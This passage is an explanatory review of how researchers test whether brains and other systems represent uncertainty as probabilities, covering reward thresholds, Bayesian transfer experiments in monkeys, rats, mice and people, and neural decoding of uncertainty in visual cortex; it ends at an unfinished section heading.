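If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2. If a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 2), or 1/3. Making both mistakes twice as bad doesn't change the threshold, because it depends only on how bad they are relative to each other.

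For the controllers, a false alarm costs 10. When running a faulty machine costs 40, a miss costs 30, because stopping would have cost 10 anyway. The threshold is therefore 10/(10 + 30), or 0.25. When running a faulty machine costs 20, a miss costs 10, and the threshold is the familiar 0.5.

We can now estimate r from a system's behavior. Suppose the system stays in the same state and treats the event as true when the threshold should be 1/3 but not when it should be 1/2. If it is following the rule, its r is between 1/3 and 1/2. We can also now detect rescaling, because a system that used r² instead of r in this calculation would switch at the wrong thresholds, as B would.

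The scale stays coarse with few cost ratios. Thresholds at 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3 divide it into four intervals, so a probability of 0.02 produces the same behaviour as one of 0.3. Locating r to within a tenth takes nine thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.9, with cost ratios from 1:9 to 9:1. The original problem remains between the thresholds, because a rescaling that leaves 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3 in place and stretches or squeezes everything between them does not change behaviour at those three cost ratios.

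The method also assumes that we know what the outcomes are worth to the system. Suppose a correct "yes" earns a monkey twice as much juice as a correct "no". If the monkey values the double portion at only one and a half times the single one, its best probability threshold for answering "yes" is 0.4 instead of 1/3. An experimenter who assumed that twice the juice was worth twice as much to the monkey would think that it was misjudging probabilities.

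### Experiments that change the rewards

Feng, Holmes and colleagues (2009), in *Can Monkeys Choose Optimally When Faced with Noisy Stimuli and Unequal Rewards?*, gave two monkeys the moving-dots task with changing rewards. Before the dots appeared, each of the two targets turned blue or red. Correctly choosing a blue target earned one unit of juice, about 0.12 millilitres, and correctly choosing a red one earned two. The four possible combinations were both low, both high, and high on either side alone. The formula gives three thresholds for the probability that the dots are moving towards the first target: 1/3 if that target's reward is double the other's, 2/3 if it is half, and 1/2 if the rewards are equal.

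Both monkeys favoured the target with the larger reward. One monkey chose the two targets equally often when about 15% of the dots were moving together towards the *less* valuable one. Given how well it could see the motion, a shift of 11.7% would have earned it the most reward. The other monkey's shifts were 15.6% and 17.5%, depending on which side had the larger reward, and its best shift was 9.9%. When both targets had the same reward, the size of that reward, one unit or two, made no clear difference to the monkeys' choices, as the formula predicts.

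On average, the monkeys lost less than 1% and 2% of the juice they could have expected through these excessive shifts. Even a shift that is wrong by 10 percentage points loses only 2 to 3%, and shifting too far loses less than not shifting far enough. Earning nearly all the available juice is therefore weak evidence that an animal has found a particular threshold.

Another result counts against a fresh calculation, which should make a monkey rely more on the rewards on days when it sees the motion less well. Feng and colleagues found little sign of this from session to session, although noisy measurements could have hidden a weak relationship. Monkeys also differ widely. In *Reward-Related Suppression of Neural Activity in Macaque Visual Area V4*, changing which direction earned the larger reward led to 40.0% more responses in the favoured direction in one monkey and 72.6% more in another.

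Recordings from the parietal cortex in *Integration of Sensory and Reward Information during Perceptual Decision-Making* (Rorie, Gao and colleagues, 2010) suggest that unequal payoffs strongly affect the starting point from which evidence accumulates but have little if any effect on how fast it accumulates. The formula requires such a head start if the brain adds up evidence as log odds, because the best rule is then to choose "true" when the log odds plus log(C_FN/C_FP) is above zero. For a target that pays double, the head start is log 2. But a monkey that had only learned one head start for each pair of colours would show the same pattern.

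In *Great Apes' Risk-Taking Strategies in a Decision Making Task*, apes chose between a safe reward of varying size and a risky one hidden under one of up to four cups. When they had not seen where the risky reward went, they found it 47% of the time with two cups, 31% with three and 24% with four, about as often as they would have by guessing. They chose the safe reward more often when it was larger relative to the risky one and when there were more cups. Their choices therefore reflected both the odds and the amounts, and they showed no sign of having learned this during the test. However, the apes could see the number of cups, so they did not need an internal signal of their uncertainty.

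The evidence from people is mixed. Whiteley and Sahani report in *Implicit knowledge of visual uncertainty guides decisions with asymmetric outcomes* that people came close to the best strategy when they made a simple visual choice under losses set by the experimenters. But Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy (2008) note in *Decision Making, Movement Planning, and Statistical Decision Theory* that people often misrepresent probabilities in traditional economic tasks.

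Zhang, Morvan and Maloney (2010), in *Gambling in the Visual Periphery*, found a more basic failure. They asked people to pick whichever of two targets they could see better, when the targets differed in contrast and in distance from the centre of gaze. Seven of the eight people made circular choices, like preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. This would not happen if each target had a single number for how well the person could see it and the person always picked the higher number. People lost 10 to 18% of their winnings through all the failures together. A threshold on one signal should at least produce a consistent ordering, but the choices in this task did not reveal one.

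### A separate threshold for every familiar context

The main objection to all these experiments is that a system could store a threshold for each context it knows. Suppose the builder gives controller A a table with two cut-offs, 0.5 for when running a faulty machine costs 20 and 0.25 for when it costs 40. A then acts as B does at both costs, without multiplying anything. A could even store the square of r instead, with cut-offs of 0.25 and 0.0625, and act the same way. An engineer who switched the cost between 20 and 40 would find the thresholds that the formula predicts and could use them to place r on a scale, but the engineer or the builder would be using that scale, not A.

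Adding more familiar contexts does not help, because a table with one row per context reproduces B's behaviour exactly for any finite list of contexts. Feng and colleagues' monkeys needed only three cut-offs, and the colours always had the same meaning. One monkey trained with the unequal rewards for two months, and the other took about five months to adapt to them. Rewards therefore had plenty of time to shape each cut-off separately.

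Changing the cost of running a faulty machine separates the two explanations. If that cost is 80, B's threshold falls to 10/80, or 0.125. At r = 0.2, B stops the machine because the expected loss from running it is 16, which is more than the 10 it costs to stop. A has no row for 80. If it uses the nearest one, it keeps the machine running until r passes 0.25.

A controller with a table might fill the gaps by drawing a straight line through the table's two entries. At a price of 30, the line gives 0.375 and the formula gives 0.333, a difference that would be hard to detect in an animal whose behaviour is noisy. At 80, the line gives −0.25, so the controller would stop the machine even if a fault were impossible, while B would still run it at r = 0.1. Contexts far from the familiar ones are therefore the most informative. If a controller finds the right cut-off at every price anyone tries,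 it must be doing something equivalent to B's calculation, and the objection no longer applies.

The first responses in a new context matter most, because subjects can soon use feedback to add a row to the table. This is a problem with animals, which usually learn about new rewards only by receiving them. Lippl and colleagues propose a way around it. People or animals first judge the tilt of a striped pattern, with the chance to opt out, while the experimenters vary its contrast and add visual noise. Their choices show how uncertain they are in each condition. The experimenters then remove the opt-out and reward one answer more than the other, at first using only a narrow range of conditions. Finally, they restore the full range and check whether choices shift by the amounts predicted from the opt-out task.

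The narrow range is there to prevent participants from learning the right responses by trial and error. If it contains only clear patterns, for example, r is always close to 0 or 1, so almost any cut-off gives the right answer. Participants can then learn from the training that one side pays double, but not where the cut-off should be.

People don't need such training, since an experimenter can tell them the new payoffs, and a language model can be given an explicit threshold in its instructions. But it is then hard to know whether the context is really new. Experimenters know which rewards a laboratory monkey has met in the task, but an adult has made many bets and trade-offs before the experiment and may already have a rule of thumb that fits.

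## Using one signal in several tasks

A table of cut-offs is even less useful for a new task than for a new price. Suppose the controller also has to decide whether to order a spare for the part. Controller A's table doesn't help, because it only covers stopping the machine. Controller B can use the r it already has. If the part is faulty and there is no spare, the delay costs 20. When r is 0.3, the expected loss from having no spare is 0.3 × 20 = 6, so B orders a spare if it costs less than 6.

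An engineer who can't see r can work out that it is close to 0.3 by watching when B stops the machine at different prices. The engineer can then predict that B will buy a spare for 5 and refuse one for 7. If B does this the first time it is offered a spare, it can't have learned the right response to spares through practice.

### Tables and separate components

In *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, Maloney and Mamassian (2009) proposed tests of this kind for seeing and moving. Bayesian decision theory combines the prior, the payoffs and the *likelihood*, which is how probable an observation is in each possible state of the world. Researchers often compare people with an ideal performer that follows the theory. Maloney and Mamassian consider near-ideal performance a necessary but weak test, and they describe a process that combines perceptual cues almost ideally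 but bears little resemblance to the theory.

One alternative to the theory is a look-up table. *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task* (Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues, 2020) explains that a learner could use trial and error to find a good response to each pairing of prior and likelihood, without representing either one. With two priors, three likelihoods and four sets of payoffs, the table needs 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 entries, while a learner that stores the components separately needs only 2 + 3 + 4 = 9.

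When a familiar prior first appears with an unfamiliar likelihood or payoff, the learner with separate components can respond well at once, but the learner with the table needs feedback to fill in the new entry. This immediate use of old components in a new combination is called *Bayesian transfer*.

Maloney and Zhang (2010), in *Decision-theoretic models of visual perception and action*, suggest comparing estimates of a person's prior for the same thing from two experiments. If the estimates differ, researchers have good reason to doubt that a single prior guides the person's behaviour.

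### Predicting the second task from the first

Studies of Bayesian transfer usually assume that people have the ideal generative model for the task. Lippl and colleagues drop this assumption in their version, *probabilistic transfer*.

The researchers first watch someone perform one task and find a generative model that would explain the person's choices. Because of model indeterminacy, a good fit alone isn't evidence that the person uses probabilities. They then teach the person a second task at only a few levels of uncertainty, ideally very low ones. Finally, they introduce other levels and compare the person's responses with the model's predictions. A match would be a coincidence unless the person uses probabilities, which would give them a reason to respond as predicted.

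This works only if the second task requires a calculation that a simpler process is unlikely to imitate. Lippl and colleagues propose two such calculations, taking expectations and changing variables.

To calculate an expectation, we find the result for each possible value of x and average the results, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the payoff is x squared, and x is equally likely to be 2 or 4. The mean of x is 3 and its standard deviation is 1. The payoff is either 4 or 16, so the expected payoff is 10. Now suppose x is equally likely to be 1 or 5. The mean is still 3, but the standard deviation is 2. The payoff is either 1 or 25, so the expected payoff is 13. A system that uses only its best estimate of x, which is 3, calculates a payoff of 9 in both cases.

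The same answers hold for any distribution with these means and standard deviations. If we write x as 3 + e, where e is the error in the best estimate, then x² = 9 + 6e + e². Since e averages zero, so does 6e, and the average of e² is the standard deviation squared. The expected payoff is 9 + 1 when the standard deviation is 1, and 9 + 4 when it is 2.

In training, x would be certain. The subject could learn that an x of 2 gives a payoff of 4 and an x of 3 gives 9, and a system that uses only its best estimate would perform perfectly. The test would then make x uncertain, at more than one level of uncertainty. If the standard deviation were always 1, a system could pass by squaring its estimate and adding 1. With a best estimate of 3, a rule that adds the standard deviation to 9 gives the correct expected payoff of 10 when the standard deviation is 1, but gives 11 instead of 13 when it is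 2. The payoff also has to be nonlinear in x. If it were 2x, the expected payoff would be 6 at every level of uncertainty, and the best estimate alone would be enough.

Changing variables means turning a distribution over one quantity into a distribution over another quantity that depends on it. Lippl and colleagues suggest asking people how long a car will take to travel between two intersections. If the intersections are 600 metres apart, the trip takes 60 seconds at 10 metres per second, 30 seconds at 20 and 20 seconds at 30. Speeds from 10 to 20 therefore cover 30 seconds of possible travel times, while speeds from 20 to 30 cover only 10 seconds, which concentrates the probability at short times. If the person's distribution over speeds is a bell curve around 20 with a standard deviation of 5, the most probable travel time is about 27 seconds. With a standard deviation of 2, it is 29.4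 seconds. Someone who just converts the most probable speed will say 30 seconds in both cases.

People could learn the conversion in good visibility and then take the test in fog.

Some calculations based on probability theory can't be used to test whether a system treats a signal as a probability. Suppose people learn to judge speed by sight and, separately, by sound, and then have to use both at once. Under probability theory, they should multiply the two likelihoods and the prior. But a system that minimises penalties, like the programmer's in the previous section, could reach the same answer by adding one more penalty for the second cue. We therefore can't tell which system people are using from their success with a new combination of cues.

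The experiment by Lippl and colleagues, described in the previous section, starts with an opt-out and then switches to unequal rewards. A numerical example shows how precise its predictions can be. A participant judges whether an arrow points clockwise or counterclockwise of a striped pattern. A correct answer pays 10 and opting out pays 7, so the participant should opt out when less than 70% sure. If the participant's uncertainty follows a bell curve, confidence reaches 70% when the arrow seems 0.52 standard deviations away from the stripes. Suppose the participant stops opting out at 2.1 degrees when contrast is low and at 0.52 degrees when it is high. The standard deviation must then be about 4 degrees at low contrast and 1 degree at high contrast.

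In the second task there is no opt-out, and a correct "clockwise" pays twice as much as a correct "counterclockwise". The participant should answer "clockwise" whenever the probability that it is correct is above 1/3. That probability falls to 1/3 when the arrow seems to be 0.43 standard deviations counterclockwise of the stripes, so the predicted switching point is 1.7 degrees counterclockwise at low contrast and 0.43 degrees at high contrast. A participant who had only learned to favor "clockwise" by a fixed number of degrees would switch at the same point in both conditions.

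It is easy to see how a brain could make these calculations if its neurons represented a distribution by *sampling*, meaning that their activity stands for one possible value of x after another. If the samples are 2 and 4, a later process can square each and average the results to get 10, without a formula. It can also change variables by converting each sampled speed into a time. Lippl and colleagues know of no work on sampling models that shows brains doing this. Networks using another proposed code, in which the overall strength of a population's firing indicates how certain an estimate is, can learn to take expectations. But nobody has shown that they can apply what they learned to new levels of uncertainty.

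### Reaching and timing with new payoffs

Some of the best evidence for transfer comes from simple movements. In experiments by Trommershäuser and colleagues that Maloney and Zhang review, people had 700 milliseconds to reach out and touch a green circle on a screen. Nobody can fully control such a fast movement, so the touches scattered around the point where people aimed. Over several hundred practice trials without penalties, people could learn how large their scatter was. The researchers then added a penalty for touching a red circle that overlapped the green one. In one version the penalty was five times the reward.

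The best place to aim depends on how much a person's touches scatter. Someone with perfect control could aim anywhere in the green area outside the red circle, but someone whose touches scatter widely has to aim further from the red. The experiment used six arrangements of the circles in random order. People's average aim points were close to the best ones, with no obvious pattern in the errors, and there was no sign that people found these points gradually after the penalties began.

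Hudson and colleagues found similar results for timing. People practised making movements of set durations, then earned 5 points for touching a target within one time window and lost 15 for touching it within another. The windows were arranged in four different ways. People's average timing was close to the best possible. The researchers also simulated a learner that adjusted its timing after every mistake. It reached about the same average times, but in 17 of 20 cases its times were more scattered than in training, while people's were not.

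Mice came close to the best strategy in a timing task by Balci and colleagues. Food arrived either at one hopper after 3 seconds or at another after 6, and a mouse had to decide when to leave the first for the second. The best time to switch depends on how common the short delay is and how well the mouse can judge time. On average, the mice switched within 436 milliseconds of the best time, and people in a similar task came within 172 milliseconds. Performance did not clearly improve between the first and last tenth of the trials in a condition, though this comparison could miss learning that took only a few trials.

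Maloney and Zhang conclude that subjects in all three tasks passed the transfer test, but they also report failures. When there were two penalty areas with different penalties, people aimed too close to the line of symmetry. This suggests that in the simpler task they may have been helped because the best aim point always lay on such a line. When people had to touch two targets in a row within a time limit, they spent slightly more time on the first even when the second was worth five times as much. In a timing task by Mamassian, people without prior training earned less than they could have.

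### Octopuses and coins

In another group of experiments, people learn the prior during the experiment and then use it with a new likelihood. Sato and Kording trained people to find a hidden target from noisy visual cues. According to Kiryakova and colleagues, people first spent 400 trials with one prior and both reliable and unreliable cues. The prior then changed, and for 200 trials it came with only one kind of cue. When the other kind returned, without any feedback, people immediately gave it a different weight than they had under the old prior, even though a table would have had no entry for this pairing.

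Kiryakova and colleagues tried a harder version with 26 people, who had to catch a hidden octopus. A white octopus and a black one each had their own typical location, and one moved around more than the other. Eight dots, described as tentacles, gave a noisy cue to where the octopus was. In the first 900 trials, the dots had a standard deviation of 0.6% or 3% of the screen's width. The last 600 also included trials with a standard deviation of 6%.

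The ideal response is a weighted average of the centre of the dots and the octopus's typical location. The weight on the dots is the variance of the octopus's location divided by that variance plus the variance of the dots' centre (a variance is a standard deviation squared). The more mobile octopus had a standard deviation of 2.5%, or a variance of 6.25. When the dots have a standard deviation of 3%, their centre, which is the average of eight dots, has a variance of 9/8, or 1.125, and the ideal weight is 6.25/(6.25 + 1.125), or 0.85. When the dots have a standard deviation of 6%, the ideal weight falls to 0.58.

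People put too much weight on the dots in both cases, and they didn't give the new, more scattered dots significantly less weight than the medium ones. In a second experiment, the researchers told 12 other people that one octopus tended to stay in a particular area while the other moved quite a bit. This group did give the new dots less weight, but still far too much. People saw the octopus's true position after every trial, so some of them might have learned the new weight from feedback. However, their weights didn't change noticeably over the last 600 trials.

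Poor performance in the new condition can occur even when transfer succeeds. Someone who overestimates how reliable the dots are will respond wrongly even if they combine the components perfectly. In *Are we really Bayesian?*, Lin, Do and colleagues (2024) therefore compared people with predictions based on their own earlier behaviour. They estimated how much uncertainty each person assigned to the prior and the likelihood, then calculated how much that person's weight on the cue should change in the new combination. The *transfer score* is the actual change divided by this predicted change, so 1 means full transfer and 0 means none. If someone's weight should fall from 0.9 to 0.7 but falls only to 0.8, the score is 0.5.

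Participants had to find a coin thrown into a pond, using five dots that represented splashes. In the first experiment, a participant might learn about an accurate thrower with tightly grouped splashes and an inaccurate thrower with widely scattered ones. After 400 trials, that participant would see the inaccurate thrower with tightly grouped splashes. From then on, participants saw their scores but not where the coin had been.

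| Group | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the two throwers one after the other | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Learned both throwers at once | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| New splashes within the range of the old ones | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| New splashes more scattered than any before | 0.35 | 0.40 |

The scores are medians, except for the first two in the first sample, which are means. The first experiment had 96 people in the first sample and 159 in the second. People made about half of the change that their own estimates implied. Lin and colleagues had expected learning about both throwers at once to make transfer harder, but found no significant difference.

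The last two rows come from the second experiment, which had two samples, of 75 and 164 people, and only one thrower. People transferred better to splashes within the range they had practised with than to splashes outside it, although the difference was statistically significant only in the larger sample. The high scores within the range are also uncertain, because people relied almost entirely on the splashes, which makes the transfer score unstable. The middle half of the scores spanned more than a full point in both samples.

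A controller that draws a straight line between the entries in its table would also do better within the familiar range than outside it. But simulated people who used this linear rule showed no transfer outside the range, whereas real people showed some. The Bayesian model also fitted the data better than the linear rule or a model that remembered individual coin positions. Lin and colleagues suggest that people may learn an approximation to the posterior that works well where they have practised and less well elsewhere.

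Another kind of test changes the components while leaving the best response the same. Someone who had learned only the responses would perform as well as before, but someone who used the components would do worse until they learned the new ones. Using this test, researchers found evidence that people use separate components when timing intervals, but not when adapting to a rotated cursor.

Lippl and colleagues don't count Sato and Kording's experiment as probabilistic transfer, because the prior and the likelihood were both bell curves and the best answer was the most probable position, which a system could find by adding penalties. The octopus and coin tasks have the same weakness, so they can show that people recombine what they have learned, but not that people treat it as probabilities. Reaching for the green circle is a better test of that, because the best aim point depends on the whole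 spread of possible touches.

### Confidence neurons in rats

We can't tell from behaviour alone which internal state carries the uncertainty from one task to another. The best neural candidates are in the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain just above the eyes. Masset, Ott and colleagues (2020), in *Behavior- And Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, recorded from single neurons there while rats made decisions based on smells or sounds. Individual neurons tracked how likely the rat's choice was to be correct, whichever sense the rat had used.

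The neurons' activity also predicted how long the rat was willing to wait for a reward after choosing, and how it changed its strategy from one trial to the next. Waiting is more worthwhile when the choice was probably right. If the signal only triggered a single response, we would expect it to predict only one of these behaviours.

The signal also seems to persist through new learning. Christensen, Ott and colleagues taught rats to respond to new stimuli and found that the confidence neurons in this region remained stable. The rats' confidence reports became better calibrated as their performance improved.

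These are correlations, but there is causal evidence about waiting. In *Orbitofrontal cortex is required for optimal waiting based on decision confidence*, Lak, Costa and colleagues inactivated the region in rats. The rats' waiting times no longer reflected their confidence properly, but their choices were as accurate as before. The region therefore contributes to the use of confidence but is not needed for the decision itself. According to a project report from the German research funder DFG, many inhibitory neurons became active just as rats gave up waiting, which may be the next step in the circuit.

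The evidence about learning involves other regions. In *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence*, rats that had been more confident learned faster when the researchers reversed the correct responses, and this benefit depended on both regions. However, the study measured confidence by waiting time. Many other studies have found that confidence on wrong answers falls as the stimulus gets clearer, but this one did not, so waiting time may have partly reflected how clear the stimulus was.

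### One signal or several copies

Confidence in one brain could be a single signal that many processes use, or several similar signals, each used by only one process. Suppose a controller has two circuits that both calculate the probability of a fault from the vibration. One circuit feeds only the decision to stop the machine, and the other feeds only the decision to order an inspection. As long as both circuits work properly, this controller behaves exactly like B.

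Some evidence supports the second possibility. The parietal neurons that tracked accuracy in Zylberberg and Shadlen's monkeys also accumulate the evidence for the choice. In people, *Separable neural signatures of confidence during perceptual decisions* found electrical activity that matched errors in the evidence behind confidence ratings better than errors in the evidence behind decisions. Confidence signals can therefore exist in several places and differ from the signals behind a choice.

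Small random errors can help to separate the two possibilities. If r reads 0.1 too high in B, B becomes too ready both to stop the machine and to order an inspection. With two circuits, an error in one affects only one decision. To look for shared errors in an animal, researchers can repeat exactly the same stimulus and check whether the same fluctuations in a neuron predict both behaviours. But an error at an earlier stage, such as the vibration sensor, would affect both decisions even with two circuits, so researchers also need to record from the earlier stages and allow for errors that began there.

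If switching off a whole brain region impairs both behaviours, the region could contain one shared signal, two separate groups of neurons or an earlier stage that feeds two signals elsewhere. Blocking the connection from the confidence neurons to one of their targets is more informative. If both targets use the same signal, this should disrupt one behaviour while leaving the neurons' activity and the other behaviour intact. Blocking the connection to the other target should disrupt the second behaviour and spare the first.

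Changing the signal by a small amount is an even better test, because it also shows whether the effects are the right size. Adding 0.1 to r should change each of B's decisions about stopping, inspections and spare parts as much as a 0.1 increase in the probability of a fault would justify. If each decision had its own circuit, changing one circuit would leave the other decisions unchanged. Such precise changes are difficult to make in a living brain but much easier in a language model, where researchers can also test transfer across decisions, as a later section describes.

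Researchers can use training to look for a shared signal without touching the brain. Suppose feedback in one task teaches an overconfident animal to be less confident. If the feedback corrected a shared signal, the animal should also be less confident in a second task before getting any feedback there. If it isn't, the tasks may use separate signals, or the animal may have changed only how it uses a shared signal in the first task.

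A system may also have no stored signal of uncertainty. It could instead keep its raw observations and calculate a probability from them whenever a task needs one. Some small networks pass a transfer test just by copying their inputs, as the next section explains.

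## Telling uncertainty apart from its causes and from copied inputs

A researcher can sometimes decode an accurate level of uncertainty from a state that does not encode uncertainty. The state may track a cause of uncertainty, such as darkness or low contrast. Or it may contain a copy of the raw input, from which a powerful enough probe can calculate the posterior itself.

### States that track a cause of uncertainty

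Suppose a pedestrian on a dark night lets a car pass before crossing. They may wait because they are unsure how fast the car is going, or because they have learned to leave more room for error in the dark, without keeping track of how unsure they are. Lippl and colleagues call this problem *representational indeterminacy*. It also arises inside the brain. If some neurons encoded the car's apparent speed and others encoded how dark it was, a decoder could calculate a whole posterior over speeds from both, even if no neuron encoded uncertainty.

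They address this by testing for *source invariance*, the earlier criterion that a signal should not depend on what caused the uncertainty. Rain and darkness both make a car's speed harder to judge. If a state takes the same value whenever the speed is equally hard to judge, the simplest explanation is that it encodes uncertainty.

*Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) expresses criteria of this kind using information theory, which measures how much we learn about one variable from another. If we already know how uncertain the pedestrian is, we learn nothing more about the darkness from a perfectly source invariant state.

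Source invariance also makes learning easier. Suppose there are five levels of rain and five of darkness. With separate signals for each, a pedestrian may have to learn 25 responses for every task, one for each combination. With a single signal of uncertainty, the pedestrian has to learn only once how the combinations affect uncertainty. Each new task then requires only a response to each level of uncertainty.

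Lippl and colleagues suggest two ways to test for source invariance. One is to compare patterns of neural activity directly. Suppose an observer judges the tilt of a faint pattern in bright light exactly as well as the tilt of a sharp pattern in dim light. Neurons that encode uncertainty should respond to both in nearly the same way, while neurons that encode contrast and brightness should respond to each quite differently. A population that encodes a mix of these would fall in between.

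The other way is *cross-decoding*, in which researchers train a decoder on one source of uncertainty and test it on another. Suppose that in bright light, the observer makes mistakes on 5% of trials at high contrast and 20% at low contrast, and a decoder learns to predict these error rates from neural activity. The researchers then show the high-contrast pattern in dim light, where the observer also makes mistakes on 20% of trials. The decoder should predict 20% if it relies on a signal of uncertainty, but 5% if it relies on a signal of contrast.

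A state could pass both tests and still be too general. For example, an animal might become more alert whenever it is unsure of anything. Lippl and colleagues therefore also require *feature specificity*, meaning that the state encodes uncertainty about one particular feature. To test whether neurons encode uncertainty about tilt, researchers can make the pattern's colour or shape harder to judge while keeping the tilt easy to judge; the neurons' signal should not change. Controller B needs the same kind of specificity if its machine has two parts that can fail, because knowing that something is probably wrong would not be enough to decide which spare part to order.

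These tests only work if uncertainty can vary while the estimate stays the same. Suppose a system always treats its estimates of distance as accurate to within 10%. It represents 10 metres as 9 to 11 metres, and 15 metres as 13.5 to 16.5. Because the range follows from the estimate, nobody could tell this system apart from one that stores only the estimate and applies the 10% margin later.

### Decoding uncertainty from visual cortex

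Gross describes two experiments that looked beyond behaviour for uncertainty in the brain. In the first, van Bergen and colleagues (2015) asked people to report the tilt of striped patterns while a scanner recorded activity in V1, V2 and V3, areas of the cortex that handle the early stages of vision. From the activity on each trial, they decoded a likelihood function, which gives the probability of that activity for each possible tilt. If the function was wide, many tilts could have produced the activity, so the brain had less precise information about the tilt.

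The decoder relied on the theory of *probabilistic population codes*, in which the spikes of many neurons together encode a probability distribution. To find the logarithm of the likelihood of a tilt, we multiply each neuron's spike count by the logarithm of its average response to that tilt, add up the results and then add a constant. For example, suppose there are two neurons and two equally probable tilts, 0 and 30 degrees. The first neuron fires 8 spikes on average at 0 degrees and 4 at 30, and the second does the reverse. Each spike from the first neuron then doubles the odds in favour of 0 degrees, and each spike from the second halves them. If the neurons fire 6 and 4 spikes, the odds are 4 to 1, so the probability of 0 degrees is 0.8. If higher contrast makes them fire 12 and 8 spikes, the odds are 16 to 1, and the probability is 0.94. (A scanner does not measure spikes, so van Bergen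 and colleagues needed further assumptions.)

This example also helps answer an objection from Block, who points out that neurons tuned to 30 degrees fire quite a lot when a person looks at a vertical line, although the line doesn't look as if it might be tilted by 30 degrees. Gross replies that in a population code, a neuron's firing rate is not the probability of the tilt it is tuned to. In the example, the second neuron fires 40% of the spikes in both cases, but the probability of 30 degrees is 20% in the first and 6% in the second.

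Van Bergen and colleagues found that people's reports varied less when the decoded likelihood was narrower, even among trials with exactly the same tilt. When the likelihood was wider, people also showed a stronger *oblique bias*, a tendency to see lines just off vertical or horizontal as more tilted than they are. Models of this bias predict that it grows with uncertainty.

Gross thinks it matters that the researchers decoded a likelihood from each trial, because pooling many trials would produce a distribution even if the brain settled on a single tilt each time, with some random error. He also notes that the width of the neural response itself did not predict how much people's reports varied. This counts against one version of Block's alternative, in which neurons that favour different tilts compete and only the strength of their firing matters.

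Later studies used similar methods. Geurts, Cooke and colleagues (2022), in *Subjective confidence reflects representation of Bayesian probability in cortex*, found that people's confidence followed the shape of the distribution decoded from their visual cortex. In *Contrast-related uncertainty is represented probabilistically in visual cortical activity*, the researchers showed people patterns at 1%, 5% and 10% contrast. The decoded uncertainty was greater at lower contrast, and these changes predicted people's behaviour. But because contrast was the only source of uncertainty they varied, a state that tracked contrast rather than uncertainty could produce the same result.

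The second experiment Gross describes comes from *A neural basis of probabilistic computation in visual cortex* (2020). Walker, Cotton, Ma and Tolias used electrodes to record from monkeys that sorted drifting striped patterns into two classes. Both classes had the same average tilt, but the tilts in one were more spread out.

The best way to sort the patterns depends on how well the monkey can see them. Suppose tilts in the narrow class have a standard deviation of 3 degrees and those in the wide class 12 degrees. If the monkey's estimate of the tilt has a typical error of 2 degrees, it should answer "narrow" whenever the pattern seems within 5.9 degrees of the average. If the typical error is 10 degrees, even patterns from the narrow class will often seem far from the average, so the monkey should answer "narrow" up to 12.6 degrees.

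The researchers trained a neural network on 80% of the recordings and used it to decode a likelihood function from each trial in the remaining 20%. This method required fewer assumptions than the scanner study. A model that used the full shape of the decoded likelihood predicted the monkeys' choices better than one that used only the best estimate of the tilt. Among trials with the same contrast, the decoded uncertainty was also related to the monkeys' choices.

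Van Bergen and colleagues compared trials with the same tilt, and Gross takes this to rule out that their results reflected some feature of the stimulus. Lippl and colleagues are less sure about comparisons of this kind, because the brain's estimate of a feature can vary while the feature stays the same. Suppose the true contrast is always 20%, but noise in the monkey's brain makes it seem like 15% on one trial and 25% on another. Neurons that encoded this apparent contrast would appear to track uncertainty, and another region could use them to calculate uncertainty. Holding the true contrast fixed therefore excludes only neurons that follow the true contrast. To exclude neurons that follow the apparent contrast, researchers need a second source of uncertainty.

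Another option is to study uncertainty that does not come from poor viewing conditions. Lippl and colleagues mention Bounmy and colleagues (2023), who studied people's uncertainty about how often different patterns appear. This avoids having a feature like contrast that could be confused with uncertainty, but the results may not apply to uncertainty about what people are seeing.

### Varying two sources of uncertainty

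In *Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability*, Hénaff, Boundy-Singer and colleagues (2020) tested source invariance directly. They analysed recordings from V1 and V2 in macaques viewing mixtures of drifting striped patterns. The mixtures had 16 average directions, two levels of contrast and five levels of spread, which is how much the directions within a mixture differed. Low contrast and wide spread both make the orientation harder to judge.

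The researchers proposed that the average firing of neurons encodes a feature and that variability in their *gain* encodes uncertainty about it. A neuron's gain is its overall responsiveness, which drifts even when the stimulus stays the same. In their model, a neuron that fires 10 spikes on average has a variance of 10 if its gain is constant. If the gain has a standard deviation of 0.25, the variance rises by (0.25 × 10)², or 6.25, to 16.25.

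In one neuron, lowering the contrast from 100% to 33% raised the standard deviation of the gain from 0.10 to 0.25. It also nearly tripled the uncertainty, which the researchers measured by how precisely an ideal decoder could estimate the orientation from the neuron's responses. Averaged over neurons, gain variability and uncertainty correlated at 0.80 across the combinations of contrast and spread. For individual neurons, the median correlation was 0.49. A more common measure of variability, the variance of the spike count divided by its mean, was not systematically related to uncertainty.

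To check whether different neurons responded to different causes, the researchers compared the effects of the lowest contrast and the widest spread. Neurons whose gain variability rose more at the lowest contrast also tended to show a larger rise at the widest spread (a correlation of 0.69). This is good evidence against separate groups of neurons for each cause. It is weaker evidence that equal uncertainty produces equal signals, because the correlation could be just as high if every neuron responded twice as strongly to low contrast as to a spread that caused just as much uncertainty.

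Gain variability also appeared to be specific to the features each area encodes. Neurons in V2 respond to visual textures, such as those of water or flowers, while neurons in V1 do not. When the monkeys saw images without a clear texture, gain variability rose in V2 but not in V1.

Hénaff and colleagues offer a simple mechanism for these results. Neurons in the visual cortex divide their responses by a term that grows with the total activity of their neighbours. If this term carries a fixed amount of noise, the noise matters more when the term is small. For example, noise with a standard deviation of 1 changes a term of 10 by about 10%, but a term of 4 by about 25%. Lower contrast reduces total activity, which makes the term smaller and the gain more variable. Gain variability could therefore rise with uncertainty without any process calculating that uncertainty.

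Gain variability works as a signal only if the brain uses it. In simulations, the researchers could decode both orientation and gain variability from a brief response of many neurons. But as Lippl and colleagues point out, the study included no behaviour, so we don't know whether the monkeys' brains use this information. They also cite Aston and colleagues (2023), whose study suggests that the brain may represent uncertainty from its own noise more accurately than uncertainty from the environment. If so, its signals are not fully source invariant.

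### Networks that pass a test by copying

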